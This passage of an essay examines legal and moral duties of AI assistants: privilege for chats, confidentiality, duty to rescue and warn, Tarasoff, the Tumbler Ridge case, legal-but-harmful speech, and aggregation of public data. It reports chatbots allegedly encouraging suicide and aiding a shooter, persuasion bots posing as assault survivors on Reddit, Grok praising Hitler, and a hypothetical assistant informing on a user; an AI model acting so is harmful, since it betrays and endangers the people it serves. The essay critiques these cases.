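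Arizona legislators tried to close the gap with one sentence. Arizona House of Representatives' *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (2026) would have made a conversation with an AI privileged whenever the same conversation with a human professional would be. The bill passed the House, but a Senate committee held it in March and it died in June, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A privilege this broad would risk what the International Center for Law & Economics calls "privilege laundering", in which people share ordinary evidence with a chatbot to keep it out of court.

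Agents complicate the matter further because they can read files that nobody has deliberately shown them. On 2 December 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark, had violated a protective order by giving OpenAI's Codex access to confidential files without the safeguards the order required. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that the judge treated the access itself as submitting the files. The ruling concerns a court order, but someone who lets an agent search all his messages may also be sharing his friends' secrets.

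### What an assistant could repeat

Privilege limits what a court can demand, but not what a company may volunteer or how it may use a confidence itself. Suppose an employer offers its staff a well-being assistant, a law-bound agent that works for the employer, and a woman tells it that she is drinking heavily and may leave her husband. If the terms of use permit disclosure and no privacy statute forbids it, the assistant could tell her manager, who is deciding whom to promote.

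Some laws would stop it. In Europe, data protection law restricts the use of health information and limits companies to the purposes for which they collected it. Utah prohibits providers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users tell them, with some exceptions. Bills in Florida, New York and Utah in early 2026 also included limits on sharing chat data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026).

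A company that promises secrecy can face legal action for breaking that promise. In 2023 the counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of promising to keep customers' health information private and then sharing it with advertisers. A law-bound agent's principal would learn from such cases to promise less, in terms of service that hardly anybody reads.

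Baier's test for arrangements like this is, roughly, that trust is morally decent if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on to maintain it. The employer relies on the woman not having thought about who can read her messages. She would stop writing if she knew that, so the employer has wronged her even though she clicked "agree".

Disclosing a secret is not always a betrayal. TechSpot reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida user who repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend, and that he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Baier's friend would have reported him too, because being trusted with a secret includes being trusted to know when to reveal it.

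### Information fiduciaries

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a more general remedy in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that companies that collect people's information and invite their trust should owe them duties somewhat like a doctor's or a lawyer's. The companies would have to keep confidences, take care not to harm their users, and be loyal, which means not using people's information against them. They could still make money from data, as a doctor makes money from patients, but they couldn't act like "con men" who win trust in order to abuse it.

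Balkin chose this model for a constitutional reason. A law that restricts what companies say about people may violate the First Amendment, but nobody thinks a lawyer has a free-speech right to publish a client's secrets.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and Khan and Pozen argued that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't also be loyal to the users whose attention it sells. A doctor may earn more by ordering another test, but a doctor's whole business doesn't depend on holding patients' attention. They also feared that calling dominant companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or banning the worst practices.

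Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that shareholders' interests never excuse breaking the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. This answers the objection about company law, but it answers the one about advertising only if courts are willing to rule that a company's main source of income is disloyal. Balkin accepts that some business models would have to change.

The proposal looks stronger for AI assistants than it did for the social networks that Khan and Pozen had in mind. People ask an assistant for advice and explain why they need it, much as they would with a professional, and many pay for the assistant directly. A duty of loyalty would forbid the companion agent to undermine the woman's confidence and would forbid the well-being assistant to inform on her. It would also supply part of what Rakoff found missing in *Heppner*, though no statute could make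 the relationship human.

The woman has told the companion chatbot about her husband's breakdown at thirty, but this duty would do little for him because it is owed only to users.

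## Failing to help when no law requires it

In the common law, most duties to help depend on a relationship, as a duty of loyalty does. Someone who sees a stranger drowning can usually watch without breaking any law.

The case that American law students read on the duty to rescue began in September 1957. John Bigan, who ran a strip mine in Pennsylvania, asked two visitors to help him start a pump in a trench that held eight to ten feet of water. One of them, a mine operator named Joseph Yania, jumped in from a wall at least 16 feet high and drowned. His widow sued, saying that Bigan had taunted Yania into jumping, failed to warn him, and then done nothing to save him.

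In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Yania's widow alleged that Bigan had taunted her husband into jumping into a trench filled with water, then let him drown. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the dismissal of her suit without a trial, so the judges had to assume that her allegations were true. Justice Jones wrote that taunting a child might be negligent, but that Yania was an adult in full possession of his faculties who could see the danger as well as Bigan could. He also wrote that Bigan had "no legal, although a moral, obligation or duty" to attempt a rescue.

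### When the law requires help

*No Duty to Rescue* (Groninger) lists five exceptions to the rule. Two concern people who caused the injury, whether carelessly or innocently. A driver who knocks down a cyclist can't drive on, even if the cyclist was at fault. Another covers special relationships, such as parent and child, employer and employee, or a ship's captain and crew. In *I am Not My Guest's Keeper*, Seavey (1960) accepted that nobody has to rescue strangers but thought the court in *Yania* had overlooked the importance of Yania being there at Bigan's invitation.

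People who begin a rescue also take on a duty to carry it out with reasonable care. In 1935 a New York court let a family sue a department store that had taken a sick customer to its infirmary and left her there for six hours without medical care. If the staff had left her on the shop floor, somebody else might have called an ambulance. The last exception is for duties created by statute.

Many European countries have a general statute of this kind, and so do a few American states.

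| Place | Who must help | Main limits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Criminal Code, section 323c) | Anyone, in an accident or emergency | No substantial danger to the helper, no breach of other important duties | One year in prison |
| France (Penal Code, article 223-6) | Anyone who could help a person in peril, personally or by calling for help | No risk to the helper or others | Five years in prison and €75,000, more if the victim is under 15 |
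| Rhode Island | Anyone at the scene who knows of grave physical harm | No danger to the helper or others | Six months in prison and $500 |
| Minnesota | The same | The same | $300 |
| Vermont | Anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm | No danger, no interference with important duties, nobody else already helping | $100 |

In 2016 an 83-year-old man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, Germany. Several customers walked past him or stepped over him to use the machines before somebody called for help, and he later died. Three of the customers said they had taken him for a homeless man sleeping, but a court fined them between €2,400 and €3,600.

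### Why most American states have no such law

Hardly anyone defends Bigan's conduct. Even Scordato, who defends the American rule in *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue*, concedes that the rule fails to express ordinary morality. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the standard example in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in, though it will muddy his clothes, because he can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance.

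Some philosophers reply that letting someone die is less bad than killing them. Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people. He may drive past one person who also needs help, but he may not run over someone trapped on the road. James Rachels offered two cases that seem to show otherwise. In one, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. In the other, a man plans to do the same but finds that his own cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

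Both examples are convincing, and they are compatible because Foot's driver has a good reason not to stop, while the man by the bath has no good reason not to help. The distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters most when helping one person means sacrificing something else. It does little to excuse someone who would give up almost nothing by helping.

The legal objections are about where a duty to help would end. Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a penal code for India in 1837, thought a rich man who lets a beggar starve at his feet was probably worse than many criminals. But if the law punished the rich man, Macaulay couldn't see where to draw the line. He asked whether a surgeon in Calcutta would have to travel hundreds of miles to Meerut because nobody else in India could perform an operation. Macaulay would have punished omissions only where the law already required the act. In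 one of his examples, a man doesn't tell a traveller that the river ahead is too swollen to ford, and the traveller drowns. The man is guilty of murder if he is the traveller's hired guide, but has committed no crime if he is a passer-by.

In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), Richard Epstein objected to a legal duty to rescue on grounds of liberty. If the law can make a man save a drowning stranger because it requires little sacrifice, he asked, why can't it make him give $10 to a charity that will save a starving child? Singer would say that morally he should give it. Epstein argued that a court that enforced the first duty would have no principled reason to refuse to enforce the second, and people would no longer decide for themselves whom to help.

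Ernest Weinrib answered in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (1980) that the duty could be limited to emergencies in which someone is in physical danger and another person can help without much inconvenience. Hunger in a distant country doesn't make any one person the obvious donor, and governments can deal with it through taxes. This seems right as a reply to Epstein, and it also answers Macaulay fairly well, since his surgeon faces a long journey and his passer-by only has to speak. Some cases will be hard to classify, but the German courts have managed with similar wording for decades.

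Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, raises the more practical difficulty that a legal duty to help may discourage witnesses from coming forward later. A woman who hears a scream and does nothing may feel ashamed the next morning and want to go to the police. If her silence was a crime, she has a reason not to go, because she would be reporting her own offense.

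### How often people fail to help

The law professor David Hyman spent more than four years counting rescues and failures to rescue in the United States. According to the University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*, he found an average of 1.7 failures to rescue a year, compared with 263 rescues that put the rescuer at risk and 1,003 that didn't, or about 740 rescues for every failure. About 100 people a year died trying to save somebody else. *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009) describes one rescuer, Charles Schulze, a 73-year-old lawyer who pulled two boys out of the surf in Florida and collapsed as he reached the beach.

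The study is good evidence that Americans often help without being forced to and that rescuing is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that failures to help are rare. Hyman took his non-rescues mainly from the news and his rescues from organisations that give awards for heroism. Most rescuers never get a medal, but people who walk past a man lying in a doorway usually leave no record unless a camera films them, as one filmed the bank customers in Essen.

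Hyman later told the news site ATTN that a duty to call professional rescuers is easier to defend than a duty to help in person, because the caller doesn't risk becoming a second victim. An AI assistant could usually perform only the duty to call, since it can tell somebody what it has noticed but can't pull anyone out of a trench.

### What an assistant may leave unsaid

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a week of breakfasts for her father. She mentions that he has arthritis and takes his methotrexate every morning. People with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose daily can kill them. The assistant has this information and she evidently doesn't. It sends her the breakfast plan and says nothing about the drug.

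A human caterer who knew about methotrexate and kept quiet would be contemptible, but in most American states he would have no legal duty to warn the father, so a law-bound agent could keep quiet too. Rhode Island's duty to help applies only to people at the scene, and the agent might argue that it wasn't there. Vermont's law has no such condition and might require a warning, with a $100 fine for failing to give one. If the user had asked for a pill schedule instead, an assistant that wrote "daily" on it would have helped create the danger, and its silence would be much harder to defend.

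Liability gives companies a selfish reason to prefer that their assistants stay silent. If an assistant regularly warns people about their medicines, they may come to rely on its warnings, and its maker could then be liable when it fails to give one. Plaintiffs already use this exception against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking. A company could reduce that risk by training its assistant never to mention medicines unless asked, but that would be worse for almost everybody.

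Epstein's argument is a weak defense of the assistant's silence. He wanted to protect people's freedom to run their own lives, and an assistant gives up no personal time by adding a sentence about methotrexate. Its maker has some claim to design the product as it likes, but companies already accept limits on that freedom, such as warning labels on ladders.

Legislators have gone further on suicide. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a safety protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to a crisis line. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

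SB 243 doesn't require anyone to call a relative or an ambulance. A law-bound companion agent could show the hotline number whenever a user mentions suicide and then go back to chatting, without asking whether she is in immediate danger. The statute also has no provision for users who threaten other people.

In a lawsuit against Google, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son, Jonathan Gavalas, to kill himself so that they could "be together". According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), the complaint says that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and that nobody restricted it. If the allegations are true, the case involves both causing harm and failing to help, since the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself and the company did not restrict his account.

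### *Tarasoff* and the therapist's duty

When the danger is to someone else, the nearest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians asked the campus police to detain him. The police questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he later killed her.

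California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Therapists in California can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 more that permit a warning but don't require one.

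*Tarasoff* is an exception for special relationships, and a court may decide that a chatbot company doesn't have one with its users. A therapist has training and sees the same few dozen patients for months. A company has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through what they type, and a user may talk about violence without naming anybody. Lior nevertheless favours a narrow duty for cases that software has flagged and people have reviewed. She argues that this duty would be easier to impose on companies than on therapists, because users have weaker legal rights to confidentiality than patients do. That helps the person in danger, but it would be a poor reason to keep users' rights weak.

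### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to a school and killed six more people and herself. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account the previous June.

Ann O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the user's account and employees had reviewed it. They banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning", so the company did not tell the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name.

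The disagreement is about the decision in June. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that represents plaintiffs, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the shooter's activity and some wanted to contact the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI declined to give the province the chats, so outsiders can't judge how alarming they were.

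O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon and a date. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. New criteria don't help with cases reviewers have already closed. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review again everything it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

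OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss dozens of lawsuits by victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Wherever they are heard, a lot may depend on what ChatGPT told the shooter. She allegedly used it to get tactical advice (Kitson, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, 2026). If ChatGPT gave her any, OpenAI could no longer present itself as a bystander.

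### An assistant that informs on people

Even after a shooting like this, there are reasons for an assistant not to report everyone who sounds dangerous. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that making companies answerable for reporting private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage the companies to watch their users more closely. Many people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them, and they might stop if they thought it would call the police.

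There would also be many false alarms, because very few people are planning a murder. Every figure in this example is an assumption. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant in a year, and 100 of them are planning a killing and drop hints about it. Software flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged user is a planner is

90 / (90 + 100,000) = 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100.

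Now suppose that employees review every flagged account. They report 80% of the planners who reach them and dismiss 99% of the others.

| Assumed figures | Planning a killing | Not planning one | Share planning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Users the software flags | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Users the company reports | 72 | about 1,000 | 6.7% |

The police would hear about 14 harmless people for every person planning a killing, and 28 planners would go unreported. Many people would accept that to prevent up to 72 killings. But if only 10 users were planning a killing, about 140 harmless people would face a police visit for every planner reported. Some would be novelists, and some would be in the middle of a breakdown, when an armed officer at the door can make things worse.

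These numbers support something like Lior's narrow duty, with people rather than software deciding whom to report. They also show that without the review, nearly every report would be false. A duty that depends on what a company knows could tempt the company to stop looking, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness as an excuse. A criminal penalty for late reports would also raise Volokh's problem. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI gave the police the second account as soon as the company found it, but a company that expected prosecution might have called its lawyers first.

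Companies can also take milder steps than calling the police, such as locking an account. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI not to unlock the account of a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend, as Bloomberg Government reports in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Van Rootselaar's second account shows how easily a determined user can get round a ban, but a mistaken ban does much less damage than a mistaken arrest.

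Speaking to the user does even less harm. If the woman's father does have an unusual prescription, a needless warning about methotrexate takes her ten seconds to read. Or suppose a man wants a stern letter to the old woman next door because her television has been blaring since Sunday, and he also complains that her newspapers are piling up in the hall. A law-bound agent would write the letter, but a decent assistant would suggest that he knock on her door first, in case something has happened to her. The assistant wouldn't have to report anyone to do this.

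## Harmful speech that the law protects

American law lets people say almost anything, just as it lets them keep quiet about almost any danger. A man can legally publish an essay arguing that slavery was a kindness, or tell his followers that a vaccine will make their daughters infertile. People who debate internet regulation call speech "legal but harmful" when no law forbids it but it does, or is likely to do, serious harm. How much speech falls into this category varies greatly by country.

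### Three posts

The main American test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm. In the footage, hooded men with guns burn a cross, and Brandenburg says there may have to be some revenge if the government goes on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if their speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Ohio's statute punished mere advocacy, so the Court struck it down.

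American law has no general exception for hateful speech or, since *Alvarez*, for false speech. German law is much stricter. Suppose a woman posts three statements to a few thousand followers.

| Statement | United States | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gas chambers at Auschwitz were only for disinfection | Lawful | A crime if it could disturb the public peace, with up to five years in prison | Member states must punish it if it is likely to incite violence or hatred |
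| The Muslims in this town are vermin and we should drive them out | Lawful, unless she is urging on a mob that is likely to act at once | Probably a crime, with three months to five years in prison | Member states must punish public incitement to violence or hatred |
| The measles vaccine makes girls infertile | Lawful, unless she is lying to sell something | Generally lawful | No ban, but the largest platforms must assess and reduce serious risks to public health |

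All three are harmful but legal in the United States, while probably only the third is legal in Germany. Fourteen EU countries make Holocaust denial a crime, according to Israel National News.

Stricter laws have drawbacks. In 2021 Hamburg police searched a home over a tweet that called a city minister a mildly obscene name, and a court later held the search unlawful. Such laws also leave much harmful speech lawful. A post that says Muslims will never fit in, and that the town was nicer before they came, is lawful in Germany too. It may do more harm than the post about vermin, because more people will take it seriously.

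A law-bound agent in Ohio would write all three posts for the woman, and could give her five hundred versions of each before lunch.

### How Britain dropped "legal but harmful"

As it stood in 2022, the British government's Online Safety Bill would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks to adults from certain kinds of lawful content, such as material promoting self-harm, and say how they would deal with it. The bill would not have required them to remove the content. Slaughter and May's *UK Government scraps controversial proposals to tackle legal but harmful content* reports that in July nine senior Conservatives demanded that the government drop these provisions, warning that a future government could use them to restrict free speech. The government dropped the provisions in November.

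The UK government argued mainly, in *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, that the duties would encourage companies to remove too much. A company will delete a lawful post if it risks a fine for mishandling the post and risks nothing by deleting it. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, also objected that the duties would create a "quasi-legal category" of speech.

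LBC's *Government accused of 'watering down' Online Safety Bill* (2022) quotes Ian Russell, who could only see the removal of a whole clause as watering down the bill. Two months before the article, a coroner had found that material about self-harm and depression on social media contributed to the death of his daughter Molly, who killed herself at 14. The bill kept its duties to protect children, but someone who is suicidal at 17 may well still be suicidal at 18, when those duties no longer apply to them.

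In place of the dropped duties, platforms would have to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service and give adults tools to filter what they see. Donelan (2022), in *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, told Parliament that control would rest with individuals rather than "anonymous committees in Silicon Valley". The filters give individuals some control, but the companies could still set any terms they liked, so they still decide which lawful posts come down. The government was right about the incentive to delete too much, but it mostly just kept ministers out of the decision.

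The government also abandoned a proposed crime of sending, without a reasonable excuse, a message intended to cause at least serious distress. The brother's letter to his sister closely fits that description. The government had meant the new crime to replace parts of the Malicious Communications Act. When it dropped the proposal, it kept those parts, which may already cover the letter.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

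AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that if American courts decide the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, most lawsuits over chatbots' words will probably fail unless the plaintiffs can satisfy the incitement test. That test comes from *Brandenburg*, a case about a man addressing a rally. A chatbot that encourages one person's suicidal thoughts over several months may not urge anything imminent until the last night, and it is hard to say what its words are "directed to".

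*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known case on whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. The company asked for dismissal, comparing its chatbots to the characters a player talks to in a video game, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Garcia's lawyers replied that speech requires a human being who means to communicate something. They relied partly on an old case in which the judges saw no need for a talking cat's owners to assert his rights, since he could speak for himself, as described in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

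On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Courthouse News reports that she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot). She was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech "at this stage". But she ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center. The parties then settled, so no appeals court will review her decision.

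Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output partly because listeners have a right to receive information, whatever its source. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), he said that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle himself has no First Amendment rights. This argument is strong against censorship. Without some protection, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders, an example from Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The argument is weaker in a case like Garcia's, because a right to hear something doesn't obviously excuse the company whose product harmed the person who heard it.

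Barthold's other reason is that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave, much as an editor does. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke on the same panel, thinks that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't. She seems right, because developers often don't know what their chatbot wrote until the news reports it, whereas an editor reads an article before printing it.

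Later rulings haven't settled the matter. In August 2026 a judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A lawyer could describe a flattering chatbot the same way. In October a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

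### How well chatbots persuade

The legal question matters more if chatbots often change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how persuasive they are in three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. (Giglietto's summary of the published version, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357, perhaps because some people took part more than once.) Participants rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

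The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. The researchers also measured what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
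| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.43 |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make that information less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive conditions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such a system made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

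The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model makes false claims because it runs out of accurate ones when it has to produce 22 in nine minutes. So a law-bound agent campaigning for a candidate could misinform thousands of voters without intending to deceive any of them, and in the United States it usually wouldn't break the law.

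The participants were paid, and most people won't spend nine minutes arguing with an AI about housing policy. But the techniques don't require an expensive model. The researchers made a small free model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn.

A team from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. According to The Decoder, the team's accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the team's draft put this at three to six times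 the human rate. That figure is weak evidence, because the university said the results would not be published.

The bots claimed to be, among others, a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Another bot read users' profiles so that the replies could appeal to them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

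Reddit threatened legal action and may have had a claim for breach of its terms. The forum's members had much less legal recourse. A member who changed his mind because of a survivor's account had been persuaded by something made up, but he had lost no money, so he would have struggled to sue for fraud.

### Grok praises Hitler

In early July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI updated the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic remarks. It named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler".

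No American law forbids praising Hitler, and Grok's posts urged no imminent crime, but hardly anyone thought this excused them. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI deleted posts, apologised, and blamed outdated code, which it said had made Grok echo extremist users. So even a company that had advertised its chatbot as an alternative to "woke AI" didn't treat the law as the only limit on what the chatbot should write.

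A Turkish court did ban some of Grok's posts that week, but those posts insulted President Erdoğan (The Express Tribune's *Musk’s xAI deletes Grok posts after hate speech backlash*). Later that year Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and prosecutors added the post to an investigation in which they searched X's Paris offices (PBS News' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*).

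### A right to speak and a duty to write

The American woman has a right to publish her three posts but, like the brother with his letter, she has no right to anyone's help. A printer could turn her away. If an assistant refuses, she can still type the sentence about vermin herself. The government hasn't silenced her, and if Barthold is right about editorial choices, the government couldn't make the assistant's company write the post.

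The printer comparison works less well when a few companies supply most of the help. If nearly everyone drafts letters, speeches and leaflets with the same three assistants, a view that all three refuse to express will reach the public less often and in worse prose. Unelected developers would then be deciding how widely and how well that view is expressed.

Bias is a particular worry because developers may not notice their own. A company whose staff mostly favour immigration may see a leaflet calling for more of it as ordinary politics and one calling for less as hateful. Trying to correct a bias can also produce the opposite one. After Grok posted praise of Hitler, Musk complained that avoiding both extremes was surprisingly hard and that he had spent hours on Grok's instructions without success (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*).

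Developers can check for this by swapping the sides. An assistant that writes a strong case for admitting more immigrants should write an equally strong one for admitting fewer, and one that won't call Muslims vermin shouldn't call Christians vermin. The check is useful but limited, since an assistant that refused to discuss politics would pass it. It also doesn't apply to the vaccine post, because the opposite claim is true. Treating political views alike doesn't require treating true and false statements alike. An assistant can also help anyone argue for a position while refusing to invent a rape survivor who holds it.

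Refusing too much also does harm. Novelists need bigots who sound like bigots, and moderators need examples of hate speech to test their filters. A teacher preparing a lesson on Holocaust denial might ask for the same post that the woman wants to publish, and an assistant often can't tell which of them is asking. It could write the post with each false claim marked and answered, which would suit the teacher well but be of little use to the woman.

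## Compiling public information about a person

Even accurate information can do harm if somebody collects enough of it about one person. Suppose a woman has left a man who wouldn't stop phoning her and has moved in with her sister in another city. Anyone can read these facts about her, and nobody broke a confidence to reveal them.

| Public fact | Who would normally come across it |
|---|---|
| A church newsletter thanks her for making coffee after the eight o'clock service every Sunday | Parishioners |
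| County records show which house her sister owns | Buyers, lenders, tax officials |
| A local paper's photograph shows the sisters painting the porch of the house they share | Readers in the town |
| A library's staff page has her at the front desk until nine on Tuesdays and Thursdays | Borrowers |
| A review of some curtains, signed with her first name, complains of a streetlamp outside her ground-floor bedroom | Shoppers |

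She probably wouldn't mind a stranger knowing any one of these facts, but from all of them together the man can work out where she lives, where and when she worships, which nights she comes home after dark, and roughly which window is her bedroom's. Privacy scholars call this the aggregation problem.

Combining facts can also identify someone whose name is missing from a record. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth single out 87% of Americans. A rough calculation shows why. There are about 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birthday, birth year and sex, and an average ZIP code has about 10,000 residents. On average, 10,000 / 58,400 = 0.17 other residents share a given person's combination, so the chance that nobody does is about e^(−0.17), or 84%.

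### Public records and data brokers

Americans are mostly free to collect and repeat public facts. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a father couldn't sue a broadcaster for naming his daughter, who had died after a rape, because a reporter had found her name in public court records.

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who aren't their customers. An early FTC report found that look-up services drew on public records, telephone directories and "credit headers", the identifying details at the top of a credit report. Federal law restricts reports that help someone decide on a loan, a job or a tenancy, but it gives people no general right to make brokers delete what they hold.

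California does give its residents that right. Under the state's Delete Act of 2023, one request through a public website called DROP goes to every registered broker. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026), more than 650 brokers are registered, and they began processing requests on 1 August 2026. By early October, over 550,000 people, about 1.4% of the state's population, had signed up. At least one broker had deleted data for 99% of them, and 100 or more brokers had done so for 70%.

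Brokers may keep publicly available information, such as public records. If the woman lives in California, she could have her phone number deleted from hundreds of databases, but county records would still show which house her sister owns. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a separate change. Businesses subject to the state's general privacy law have had to delete only what they collected from the customer, but from January 2027 they must also delete what they got from third parties, with some exemptions.

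### Practical obscurity

Courts have generally treated anything people can find online as public. In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman argue that this is too crude. They define information as obscure online if its context lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search, unprotected access, identification and clarity. The curtain review is obscure in this sense because few readers could tell who wrote it.

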